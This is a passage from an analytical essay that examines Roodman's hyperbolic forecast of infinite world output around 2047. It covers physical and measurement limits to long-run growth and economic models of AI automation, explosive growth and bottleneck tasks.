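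Roodman tested the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true value of the exponent B. His estimates typically missed it by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. This advantage depends on the world following his equation, and he chose the form of the shocks partly because it keeps the equation solvable. He warns that this choice may misstate how random economic history has been.

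### A median date of 2047

Roodman's data start with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure assumes four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, all in 1990 dollars. The early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas* and have the same weaknesses as in Kremer's work. Most income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. He gives the oldest estimates about a third of the weight of the newest.

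In his preferred version, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half the simulated futures. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, he puts a 95% range of 16 years either side of this median date. The table shows how the results change with the data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
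|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
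| DeLong's output figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The ancient figures have little effect on the date. Roodman tried dividing the earliest ones by about 2.7 and, separately, multiplying them by the same factor, with smaller changes for later figures, and the date moved by only three or four years. But each test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't check whether the trend between them is invented.

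Recent data matter far more. Using yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade pushes the date back by 26 years, although both cover the same period. Roodman states a mild preference for one figure per decade because booms and recessions partly cancel each other out, which in yearly data can make the long-term feedback look too weak.

The predicted date also moves later as time passes. The singularity was 31 years away with data up to 2000, and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

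Roodman also fitted the model to other quantities. For population, B is 0.56, almost the same as for world output, but the median date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because of the worldwide fall in fertility. For output per person in France, which he uses to represent the richest economies, B is 0.95 and the date is 2065, with a standard error of 43 years. The French fit is poor. When the fitted model starts in 10,000 BCE, its median path becomes infinite before 6600 BCE, so the model can't reproduce thousands of years of nearly flat incomes followed by a rapid rise.

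The model has the opposite problem when it is fitted to the million-year data. A path that starts in 1,000,000 BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only a lucky species would be around to study its history. His other explanation, that the model leaves out a great deal, seems much more likely, because the model uses the same few parameter values before and after people had language.

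### The Industrial Revolution and the slowdown

To test whether the Industrial Revolution was ordinary noise, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The chance of a result at least this extreme in either direction is about 0.1, which is weak evidence of a break. But when he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the simulations every time.

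If the model were right, these percentiles would be scattered evenly, and a high one would not tend to follow another. In Roodman's test, unrelated percentiles would show a pattern at least this strong only 0.7% of the time. He had objected to Garfinkel that a forecaster must specify how the errors should behave, and he acknowledges that his own model fails by that standard.

A simple calculation shows how far current growth is from the forecast. Leaving out shocks and decay, the time to a singularity is 1/(g · B), where g is the growth rate. For a singularity in 2047, 21 years after 2026, with B = 0.55, growth in 2026 has to be

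g = 1/(0.55 × 21) = 8.7%

In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). War and expensive oil held growth back in 2026, but the forecast for 2027 is only 3.4%. If 3.1% is the true starting rate and B is still 0.55, the singularity moves to about 2085.

Roodman's fitted values already imply underlying growth of about 7% in 2019, but output in his data grew by only 2.9% that year. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from recent growth rates. Since output in 2019 was far larger than at any earlier time, the growth rate it calculates is far higher too.

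A few years of slow growth can't refute the model, but only because it allows for yearly swings in output much larger than the real ones. On the model's path to 2047, output should have risen by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026. Growth of 3.5% a year would have raised it by only 27%, yet the fitted values give roughly a one in five chance of growth that low or lower. They also imply that output at its 2019 level should shrink in about one year in four, and more often at the lower levels of earlier decades. In Roodman's data, it shrank once between 1950 and 2019.

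### What a probability of 10^-69 measures

Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a probability of about 10^-69 that output never becomes infinite. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the equation lets output avoid infinity only if decay overtakes growth. By his estimates, this happens only when world output is below about $69 million, which would support some 170,000 people at subsistence. Random shocks would have to shrink the economy about a millionfold to reach that level. The equation does not include any shortage of land, fuel or births that could slow growth in a large economy.

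Even within the model, the figure is very uncertain. Its standard error is nearly fifty times the figure, and the other three choices of data in the first half of the table give probabilities from about 10^-43 to 10^-153. The result depends on the decay rate, which the data barely constrain. Raising that rate by one standard error, with everything else fixed, raises the probability from 10^-69 to about 10^-53.

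None of these differences matter for a forecast about the world, because the chance that the model is wrong is so much larger. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the equation will keep describing the economy, and thinks an explosion has a 50% chance if it does not. Their probability of no explosion should be half of the remaining 1%, or 0.5%. If they were only 10% sure of the equation, it should be 45%. Replacing 10^-69 with 10^-20 would not noticeably change either figure. Confidence of 99% would be far too high for a model that has failed one of its own tests and overestimated recent growth.

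The 16-year range around 2047 also assumes that the equation is right. It reflects only how precisely the data determine the median date, so it excludes even the spread of dates caused by the model's random shocks.

### The theory of steady growth

Roodman's best argument for taking his model seriously comes from economic theory. In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, an economy uses labour, capital and technology to produce output. Growth settles at a steady rate because the model assumes, without explaining why, that labour and technology grow at steady rates. But richer societies can spend more on research, health and education as well as on machines. When Roodman lets output add to all the inputs, steady growth almost never occurs.

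He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit of technology and one of everything else, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment raises each input from 1 to 2. Twice the workers and machines, each twice as productive, make 4 units of output. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 units to each input, which raises each to 6 and output to 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold, and would grow 49-fold in the next generation.

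A system like this can also decay. Roodman simulated two economies whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by 0.3%. One stagnated for centuries and then exploded around 1800, and the other dwindled.

Roodman concludes that steady growth, unlike accelerating growth, has no straightforward explanation. The economist Charles Jones attributes steady growth to rising population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. This is a fair challenge to Jones's explanation but not a decisive one, because the share of people who work in research may have risen enough to make up for slower population growth, though that share cannot rise forever.

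The inside view starts with falling birth rates. Women had 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. Even the UN's high projection from 2019 had population growth slowing to 0.7% a year by 2100. If output per person in every country eventually grows as it has in the United States, the world economy will grow by about 2.5% a year or less. Growth in the richest countries gives little reason to expect more. According to Open Philanthropy, their output per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

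Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that theory can explain both why growth accelerated in the past and why it has been steady recently. Rising output used to increase the population, which helped drive the acceleration, but this feedback stopped once richer families began having fewer children.

In Roodman's equations, whether growth can explode may depend on whether more output still raises population. Let φ describe how research gets harder, so that each time technology doubles, the advance that a fixed research budget buys is multiplied by 2^φ. In his example economy, where more output tends to raise population, growth can explode if φ is above −9. If population does not depend on output, the same formula requires φ to be above about −1.6. Roodman's rough estimate from US data since 1930 is −3, which means each doubling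 of technology cuts the advance from a fixed budget to an eighth. At that value, the economy is explosive in the first case but not in the second. He chose the example's other values for illustration, so the thresholds are approximate, but the estimate is far from both.

The inside view is therefore the better guide as long as output no longer raises population and nothing else takes the place of additional people. Roodman replies that growth has slowed before and then picked up again, so the recent slowdown may be a pause of a century or so. That is possible, but if growth can pause for that long, a forecast of 2047 with a margin of 16 years is of very little use.

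### Explosion or collapse

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite in 2047, since physical limits would stop growth before then. He interprets the model's infinity as a sign of where output could go. If the long pattern of acceleration resumes, output could still become enormous, most plausibly because of AI. Some of the increase might come from a change in what counts as output. If AI systems keep the economic accounts a century from now, he suggests, they may include the welfare of artificial minds, which could far outnumber people.

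Roodman interprets infinity more broadly as a sign of instability, which could also end in collapse. To show this, he adds natural resources that renew slowly and are used up by production. At first the growing resources speed up the economy and bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output shoots up, it consumes resources faster than they recover. Production in this model is impossible without resources, so output then falls to almost nothing. The simulation never reaches infinity, so critics can't dismiss every model of accelerating growth just because the simplest ones do.

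Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion to make the point, and the people in the simulation never switch to other resources or use less as supplies run out. The collapse is therefore not a forecast, and neither is the explosion. He concludes only that the range of possible futures is wider than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This claim is much easier to defend than a date of 2047 but very hard to test, because a boom, a collapse or another century of 3% growth would all be consistent with it.

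## Ten thousand more years of growth and the meaning of enormous values

Steady exponential growth also leads to impossible values, though later than a model such as Roodman's, so infinite output is a less decisive objection to that model than it seems. Hanson worked out how much later in *Limits To Growth* (2009), a blog post answering an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan.

If the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years, it doubles about 667 times in 10,000 years and grows by a factor of about 10^200. Our galaxy, which holds most of the matter within a million light-years, has about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's average income, or one person 10^140 times as rich. Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of 10^3010.

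In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky repeats the calculation with 2% annual growth, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. After 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. His high estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is 5.4 × 10^69, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, because even light takes far longer than 8,200 years to cross the galaxy.

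The table shows how long different growth paths take to multiply output by 10^70, which is about 233 doublings.

| Growth path | Years until output is 10^70 times today's |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 161,000 |
| 2% a year | 8,100 |
| Doubling every 15 years | 3,500 |
| 30% a year | 610 |
| Doubling every year | 230 |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 | 21 |

Karnofsky concludes that growth as fast as today's can last for at most about 82 more centuries, so this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. A forecaster can't tell from this limit whether growth will slow in this century or about 8,000 years from now.

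### Virtual goods and the value of a life

Hanson had argued that growth could not continue at familiar rates for ten thousand more years. Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He expected working virtual reality within a century, after which everyone could rule a simulated utopia and growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue forever inside the simulations. He thought computing power would not be a serious constraint because hardly anyone would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level.

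Hanson answered with the calculation above, and also asked what people would risk for such a life. Suppose someone at subsistence level gets satisfaction that rises with the square root of income, so that four times the income is twice as good. This person can either take today's average income, twenty times higher, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times a subsistence income only if every die shows a 1. The person should choose the dice. Someone much more cautious, whose satisfaction rises with the fourth root of income, should still be willing to roll 35. Hanson thinks no human experience could be worth such odds, since films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality offers.

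The number of dice depends heavily on the assumed link between income and satisfaction. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in income adds the same amount of satisfaction, a common assumption in economics. Then 140 tenfold increases are worth only about 108 times as much as the rise from subsistence to today's average, and the person should want a chance of about 1 in 100, or two dice. Hanson's reply therefore works well against the claim that lives could become 10^140 times better, but much less well against the claim that income could grow that much.

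Caplan answered with a universe that contains one person and one perfect virtual-reality machine, in which whatever the person imagines happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether the person would give up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine, or for an arbitrarily short time in it. If some chance is too small to be worth half of that income, the machine's value is finite.

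In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to imagine how the economy could grow so large. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is that good. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. (He writes 3 × 10^8, which makes little difference here.) If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be about 3 × 10^77 of today's economies, and 2% growth would get there in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of this growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better. Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this impossible, but he thinks that anyone who learned to arrange matter so well would reach the limit quickly rather than at 2% a year.

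Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give a physical version of the argument. Since nothing travels faster than light, the matter people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. They imagine converting the whole mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10^40 people, ignoring the need for air and food, with each person producing as much every year as the entire world does now. If humanity invested everything it could today and reached that output in 100,000 years, the average return would be only about 0.1% a year. Even if each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would be 0.3%.

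These results assume a limit on how much value a kilogram of matter can produce, an assumption Caplan disputes, so Sandberg and Manheim add a more general argument. The space people could reach in 100,000 years can store at most about 10^134 bits of information, so matter can take only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. If value means that someone would choose one arrangement over another, the best arrangement is a finite number of steps above the worst.

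They say this holds even for preferences that look infinite. Someone might refuse to give up one banana for any number of blueberries. But the galaxy has only enough matter for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries, so valuing a banana at slightly more than that describes the person's choices exactly.

This is a good argument against Caplan's "forever" if current physics is roughly right. It is a weak argument against 10,000 years of growth, because the limit is so high. The number of possible arrangements has about 3 × 10^133 digits, while even 100,000 years of 2% growth would multiply output by a number with fewer than 900 digits.

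### What chained output measures

Hanson and Caplan argued as though output were a quantity of a fixed thing called value, but statisticians do not measure it that way. For a short period, they multiply the growth in each good's quantity by its share of total spending and add up the results. They then chain many short periods together. Suppose an economy produces only bread in year 0, and someone later invents the telephone.

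| Year | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Calls | Price of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 100 | $1 | 1 | $100 |
| 20 | 100 | $1 | 100 | $1 |

Nobody can value the calls at year-0 prices, because calls had no price then. Between years 10 and 20, the amount of bread people have stays the same and the number of calls rises a hundredfold. Output therefore rises 50-fold at year-10 prices but only twofold at year-20 prices. If calls take half of all spending throughout the decade, chaining gives a tenfold rise, although neither bread nor calls increased tenfold.

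The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to value all output at the prices of one base year. As *What do GDP growth curves really mean* recounts, the agency found that its growth figures depended heavily on which year it chose. The problem became urgent when computer prices collapsed. Chaining avoids this by in effect making every year a base year. This is sensible for comparing neighbouring years but makes comparisons across thousands of years very hard to interpret.

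In a hypothetical economy, people spend nearly all their income on one good until its quantity has risen tenfold. They then have enough of it, it becomes almost free, and they move their spending to a newly invented good, whose quantity also rises tenfold. After 70 such goods, chained output has grown by a factor of 10^70, although no quantity has risen more than tenfold. At 2% growth, spending would have to move to a new good about every 116 years. This is easy to imagine, and it doesn't require any atom to support six world economies.

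Karnofsky excludes this case by assuming that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable about today's output. His argument is strong under that assumption, but official growth figures do not satisfy it.

The economist Philip Trammell argues more generally, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), that chained output tracks living standards reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending between goods in the same proportions at every income. In practice, the proportions change with income. A billionaire, for example, spends a smaller share on food than someone who is starving.

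In one of his examples, food production grows by 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, as well as music. But they spend a growing share of their income on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappear, measured output falls below what it would have been if nobody had invented them, even though the economy produces the same amount of food.

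More of the same goods may also add very little to a life. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, mention Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836. A thousand times his fortune would not have bought an antibiotic, because nobody had invented one. They conclude that new and better goods are central to improving living standards, and these goods are the hardest thing for an output index to measure.

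Some economists suspect that much of ordinary growth already works this way. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) models long-run growth as the result of adding a constant number of new goods each year, rather than of exponential growth in quantity, quality or variety. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* reaches a similar result, but leaves open how much of the past century's growth this mechanism explains.

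The physicist Thomas Murphy doubts that the non-physical part of the economy can keep growing once the physical part has stopped. In a scenario from Murphy's *Limits to economic growth*, physical production stops growing when it makes up half the economy, while total output continues to rise tenfold each century. Physical goods fall to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free, so one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy therefore expects physical goods to keep a substantial share of spending, and economic growth to stop.

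The first step is plausible, but growth need not stop. If physical goods remain a quarter of all spending and their quantity never changes, while everything else grows by 2.3% a year, chained output grows by three quarters of 2.3%, or 1.7%, a year indefinitely. Growth would stop only if the share of spending on physical goods rose towards 100%.

Chained output can also grow steadily during an explosion. In another of Trammell's examples, productivity in making each good rises hyperbolically to infinity, and each new good reaches that point at a later date. By the time a good becomes unlimited, people spend practically nothing on it, and total output grows at a constant 400% a year. Trammell suggests using energy use to measure how fast people consume physical resources, and the amount they would pay to reduce their risk of death to measure how well off they are.

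### Physical ceilings

Energy use has a clear meaning at any size, so its limits are much easier to state. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) compare several of these limits with the roughly 633 exajoules the world now uses each year. One limit comes from waste heat, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning fuel or fusing hydrogen adds heat that Earth would not otherwise have received, and the planet must get hotter to radiate it away.

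Long before the oceans boiled, the heat could set off a runaway greenhouse effect. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which this happens once Earth receives 10% to just over 21% more energy than it now gets from the Sun. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before reaching the lower threshold. The table gives this limit and three from Nachtrieb and Smith. Its last column uses Murphy's growth rate of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century.

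| Ceiling | Energy use compared with today | Doublings left | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway greenhouse effect from waste heat | about 1,000 times | 10 | 300 |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 times | 13 | 400 |
| Waste heat that brings Earth's surface to 100°C | 22,000 times | 14 | 430 |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 times | 44 | 1,300 |

Even large energy reserves allow few additional doublings of energy use. The heavy hydrogen in the oceans could in principle supply the world's present energy use for 25 billion years, but growth of 3% a year would exhaust it in about 680 years. Once growth depends on energy from other stars, the speed of light limits it. The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of the distance, so for energy use to grow by 1% a year, the distance to the frontier must grow by about a third of a percent a year. At 300 light-years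 from Earth, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light.

Output could grow faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani calculate that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued, the economy could grow by 1.2% a year without using any more energy. In their models, waste heat stops growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible assumptions they use. Murphy had already argued that efficiency has limits too. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Those limits restrict how much motion or light people can get from a unit of energy, but people might come to value other things instead.

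Computation has more room to grow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that physical limits would allow about 10^40 calculations a year on Earth. By their figure, running one human brain takes 10^23 calculations a year, so this would be enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or about 23 doublings of the present population. If each worker also used as much energy as a person does now, the limit would be only ten to thirteen doublings. They think fundamental limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because present use is so far below them.

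That seems right for the limits they consider. Even with no improvement in energy efficiency, growth could continue at 30% a year for 26 years before reaching the lowest ceiling in the table. However, the need to build factories, power lines and mines could hold growth back much earlier, and no law of physics determines how fast people or machines can build them.

### How close to the singularity the impossible values are

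The hyperbola's formula shows when it would reach these ceilings. If the singularity is 21 years away and B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate, then the time left when output reaches a given multiple of today's is

time left = 21 years / multiple^0.55

| Output compared with today | Time left before the singularity | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 years | 6.7 years |
| 2 | 14 years | 4.5 years |
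| 10 | 5.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 months | 54 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 days | 29 hours |
| 10^70 | 2 × 10^-30 seconds | 7 × 10^-31 seconds |

The multiple that made Hanson's and Karnofsky's calculations absurd arrives 2 × 10^-30 seconds before the end. In that time, light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton, so no economic activity could take place. The curve has clearly failed by then, but this has no bearing on whether output could grow tenfold in the first 15 years.

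The economy reaches the energy limits sooner, but still very late. If energy use rises in step with output, the economy reaches the greenhouse limit less than six months before the singularity, uses all of Earth's sunlight 52 days before it, and would need the Sun's entire energy output about half a minute before it. Growth passes 30% a year six years before the singularity, when output is a little under ten times today's. Explosive growth therefore begins more than five years before the economy reaches the lowest of these limits.

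A ceiling on output can slow growth before the economy reaches it. If growth slowed as it does on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 times today's output, the growth rate would be 1% below the hyperbola's when output was ten times today's and 10% below when it was a hundred times. The hyperbola reaches a hundred times today's output 20 months before its singularity, so this correction changes little until the last few years.

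Karnofsky reads infinite growth as "the fastest growth possible before we hit the limits". This is a reasonable reading of the curve's end, but physical limits do not show that growth will ever get that fast. Even with those limits, the forecast for the next two decades is about as plausible as the evidence for the feedback behind it. The better objection to a singularity in 2047 is that the world economy is growing far more slowly than the curve predicts.

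## Economic models in which machines replace workers

Whether growth will speed up again depends on what makes an economy grow, so economists can't settle the question from the record of past output. They study the causes of growth with models in which workers, machines and technology combine to produce output. In many of these models, growth becomes explosive once people can use output to buy more of every input, including labour.

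Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable too until richer families began to have fewer children, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in rich countries. AI that could do people's work would make labour accumulable again.

### Returns to scale

Suppose someone copies every factory and every worker in it. Output doubles without any new ideas, because ideas are nonrival. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

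Y = A · K^β

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that do people's work. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Research spending raises A, but with diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find. If doubling the research budget eventually multiplies A by 2^e, then doubling all investment eventually multiplies output by 2^(β+e). Growth therefore accelerates if

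β + e > 1

because each increase in investment then leads to a more than proportional increase in output, which pays for even more investment. Erdil and Besiroglu take e to be about 0.32, from a study of US productivity, so any β above 0.68 is enough. The copying argument suggests that β is 1, but it could be lower if production also needs things that nobody can copy, such as land.

The condition does not determine how soon growth becomes explosive. With β = 1 and research progress proportional to spending, the equations give a scale exponent B of about 0.24, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 17-fold. Growth starting at 3% a year would take more than 120 years to reach 30%. For an explosion to happen this century, growth would therefore have to jump when AI replaces workers and also accelerate afterwards.

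### The cost of an AI worker

Such a jump is possible if AI workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technical progress at all, in which people invest in both ordinary machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At 2023 chip prices, and assuming that a human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second, they estimate the cost at about $15,000. The economy then has to save 20% of its output, which many countries have done. In this model, a tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker makes growth about five times faster.

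If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Robots are a harder problem, because the estimate covers only computing and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. That figure is too high for the whole economy, since many jobs need no robot, but it shows how much the result depends on work done only on a computer.

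### Bottlenecks

The calculations so far assume that machines can do everything people do. If they can do only some tasks, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. For two equally weighted sets of tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

where X and Z are the amounts of each set. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines make X infinite, 1/X disappears and output is 2. Infinite productivity in half of all tasks therefore only doubles output, because people can't produce any more of the other half.

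The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the factor by which output rises:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on tasks that become infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. They estimate that software is about 2% of the US economy and that work a person could do remotely on a computer is about a third. The table applies their formula to these shares and two larger ones.

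| Elasticity | Software (2%) | Computer-based work (one third) | Half the economy | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times | 8,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | 512 times | 5 × 10^11 times |
| 1 or more | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

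If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, and limited productivity in one task keeps output finite however productive the others become. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, an unlimited supply of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, so infinite productivity in software alone would make output infinite.

The formula assumes that the remaining tasks keep the same workers and machines as before. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that all the workers and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − s). At an elasticity of 0.5, with 90% of tasks automated (s = 0.9), output rises tenfold without this movement and a hundredfold with it. The actual gain is probably in between, since only some programmers could retrain as nurses or electricians, and retraining would take time.

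Nobody knows the right elasticity for such an economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. These elasticities measure different things, because a firm can substitute capital for labour by automating another task, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for each other. None of these values comes from an economy in which machines do 95% of the work. In that economy, an elasticity of 0.3 gives a 3.6-fold gain, while 0.75 gives an 8,000-fold gain.

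Automating the last tasks raises growth the most. Suppose machines take over 1% of all tasks every year and immediately become infinitely productive at them, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and workers move freely to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% a year after 50 years, when half the tasks remain. An observer would have seen nothing unusual in the growth figures up to that point. Growth reaches 23% when a tenth of the tasks remain and passes 30% only when 8% remain.

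In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as the latest form of automation. In some of their scenarios, machines do nearly everything, but growth remains limited because the economy depends more and more on the few tasks that people still do. If machines take over every task in both production and research, output can become infinite in finite time.

### How weak links slow the explosion

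Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their account, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain, but gains follow because machines keep improving faster than people do. In US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

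These results depend on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and its answers put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic" and test how much it matters, but their forecasts use the original figures.

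For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model and let machines help with that too. Automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and make further automation worthwhile. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, this feedback raises growth to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only because machines eventually take over the last tasks. If people always keep 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

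Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research in which computers invert matrices almost instantly but people still decide which matrix to invert. This fairly described most research software, but it is a claim about what machines can't yet do, so it is much better evidence for a delay than for a permanent limit.

Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints on growth.

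Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always invests the same share of its output, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets investment respond to AI. Spending on chips and research increases the computing available for AI, more computing lets AI take over more tasks, and the resulting output funds more computing. The model also includes the cost of building quickly, limits on energy, and inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Users can change these assumptions in an online version.

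*GATE* can show which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but not which of them are true. It treats automation as depending only on computing, leaving out the supply of training data, and its list of tasks is fixed. It also assumes a planner who invests in everyone's interest and, in the basic version, foresees the future perfectly. An optional version adds uncertainty, because investors who don't know whether AI will succeed may spend less.

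### Objections and probabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu use Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, but also require output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They report that Davidson tentatively gives explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves consider it about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all of the tasks in the economy, and they think any probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

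They consider nine objections, including regulation. Because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large, they expect rules on it to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep skilled workers and new machines from leaving the country, but people smuggled them out. England, however, was restricting exports while leaving its own factories free to use the machines. A rule that a human must decide court cases or supervise hospital treatment is easier to enforce, and each such rule preserves a weak link.

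People may also prefer that humans do certain tasks. Audiences still watch human chess champions even though computers play better, and many patients may prefer a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu use the bottleneck formula to estimate how much this would limit growth. If humans still do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third, output rises eightfold, which gives 30% annual growth only if the rise happens within about eight years. If humans do a tenth of tasks and the elasticity is about 0.7, which they find more realistic, output rises about 3,200-fold, enough for three decades of 30% annual growth. The same calculation applies to the concern that companies won't trust AI to act without human supervision.

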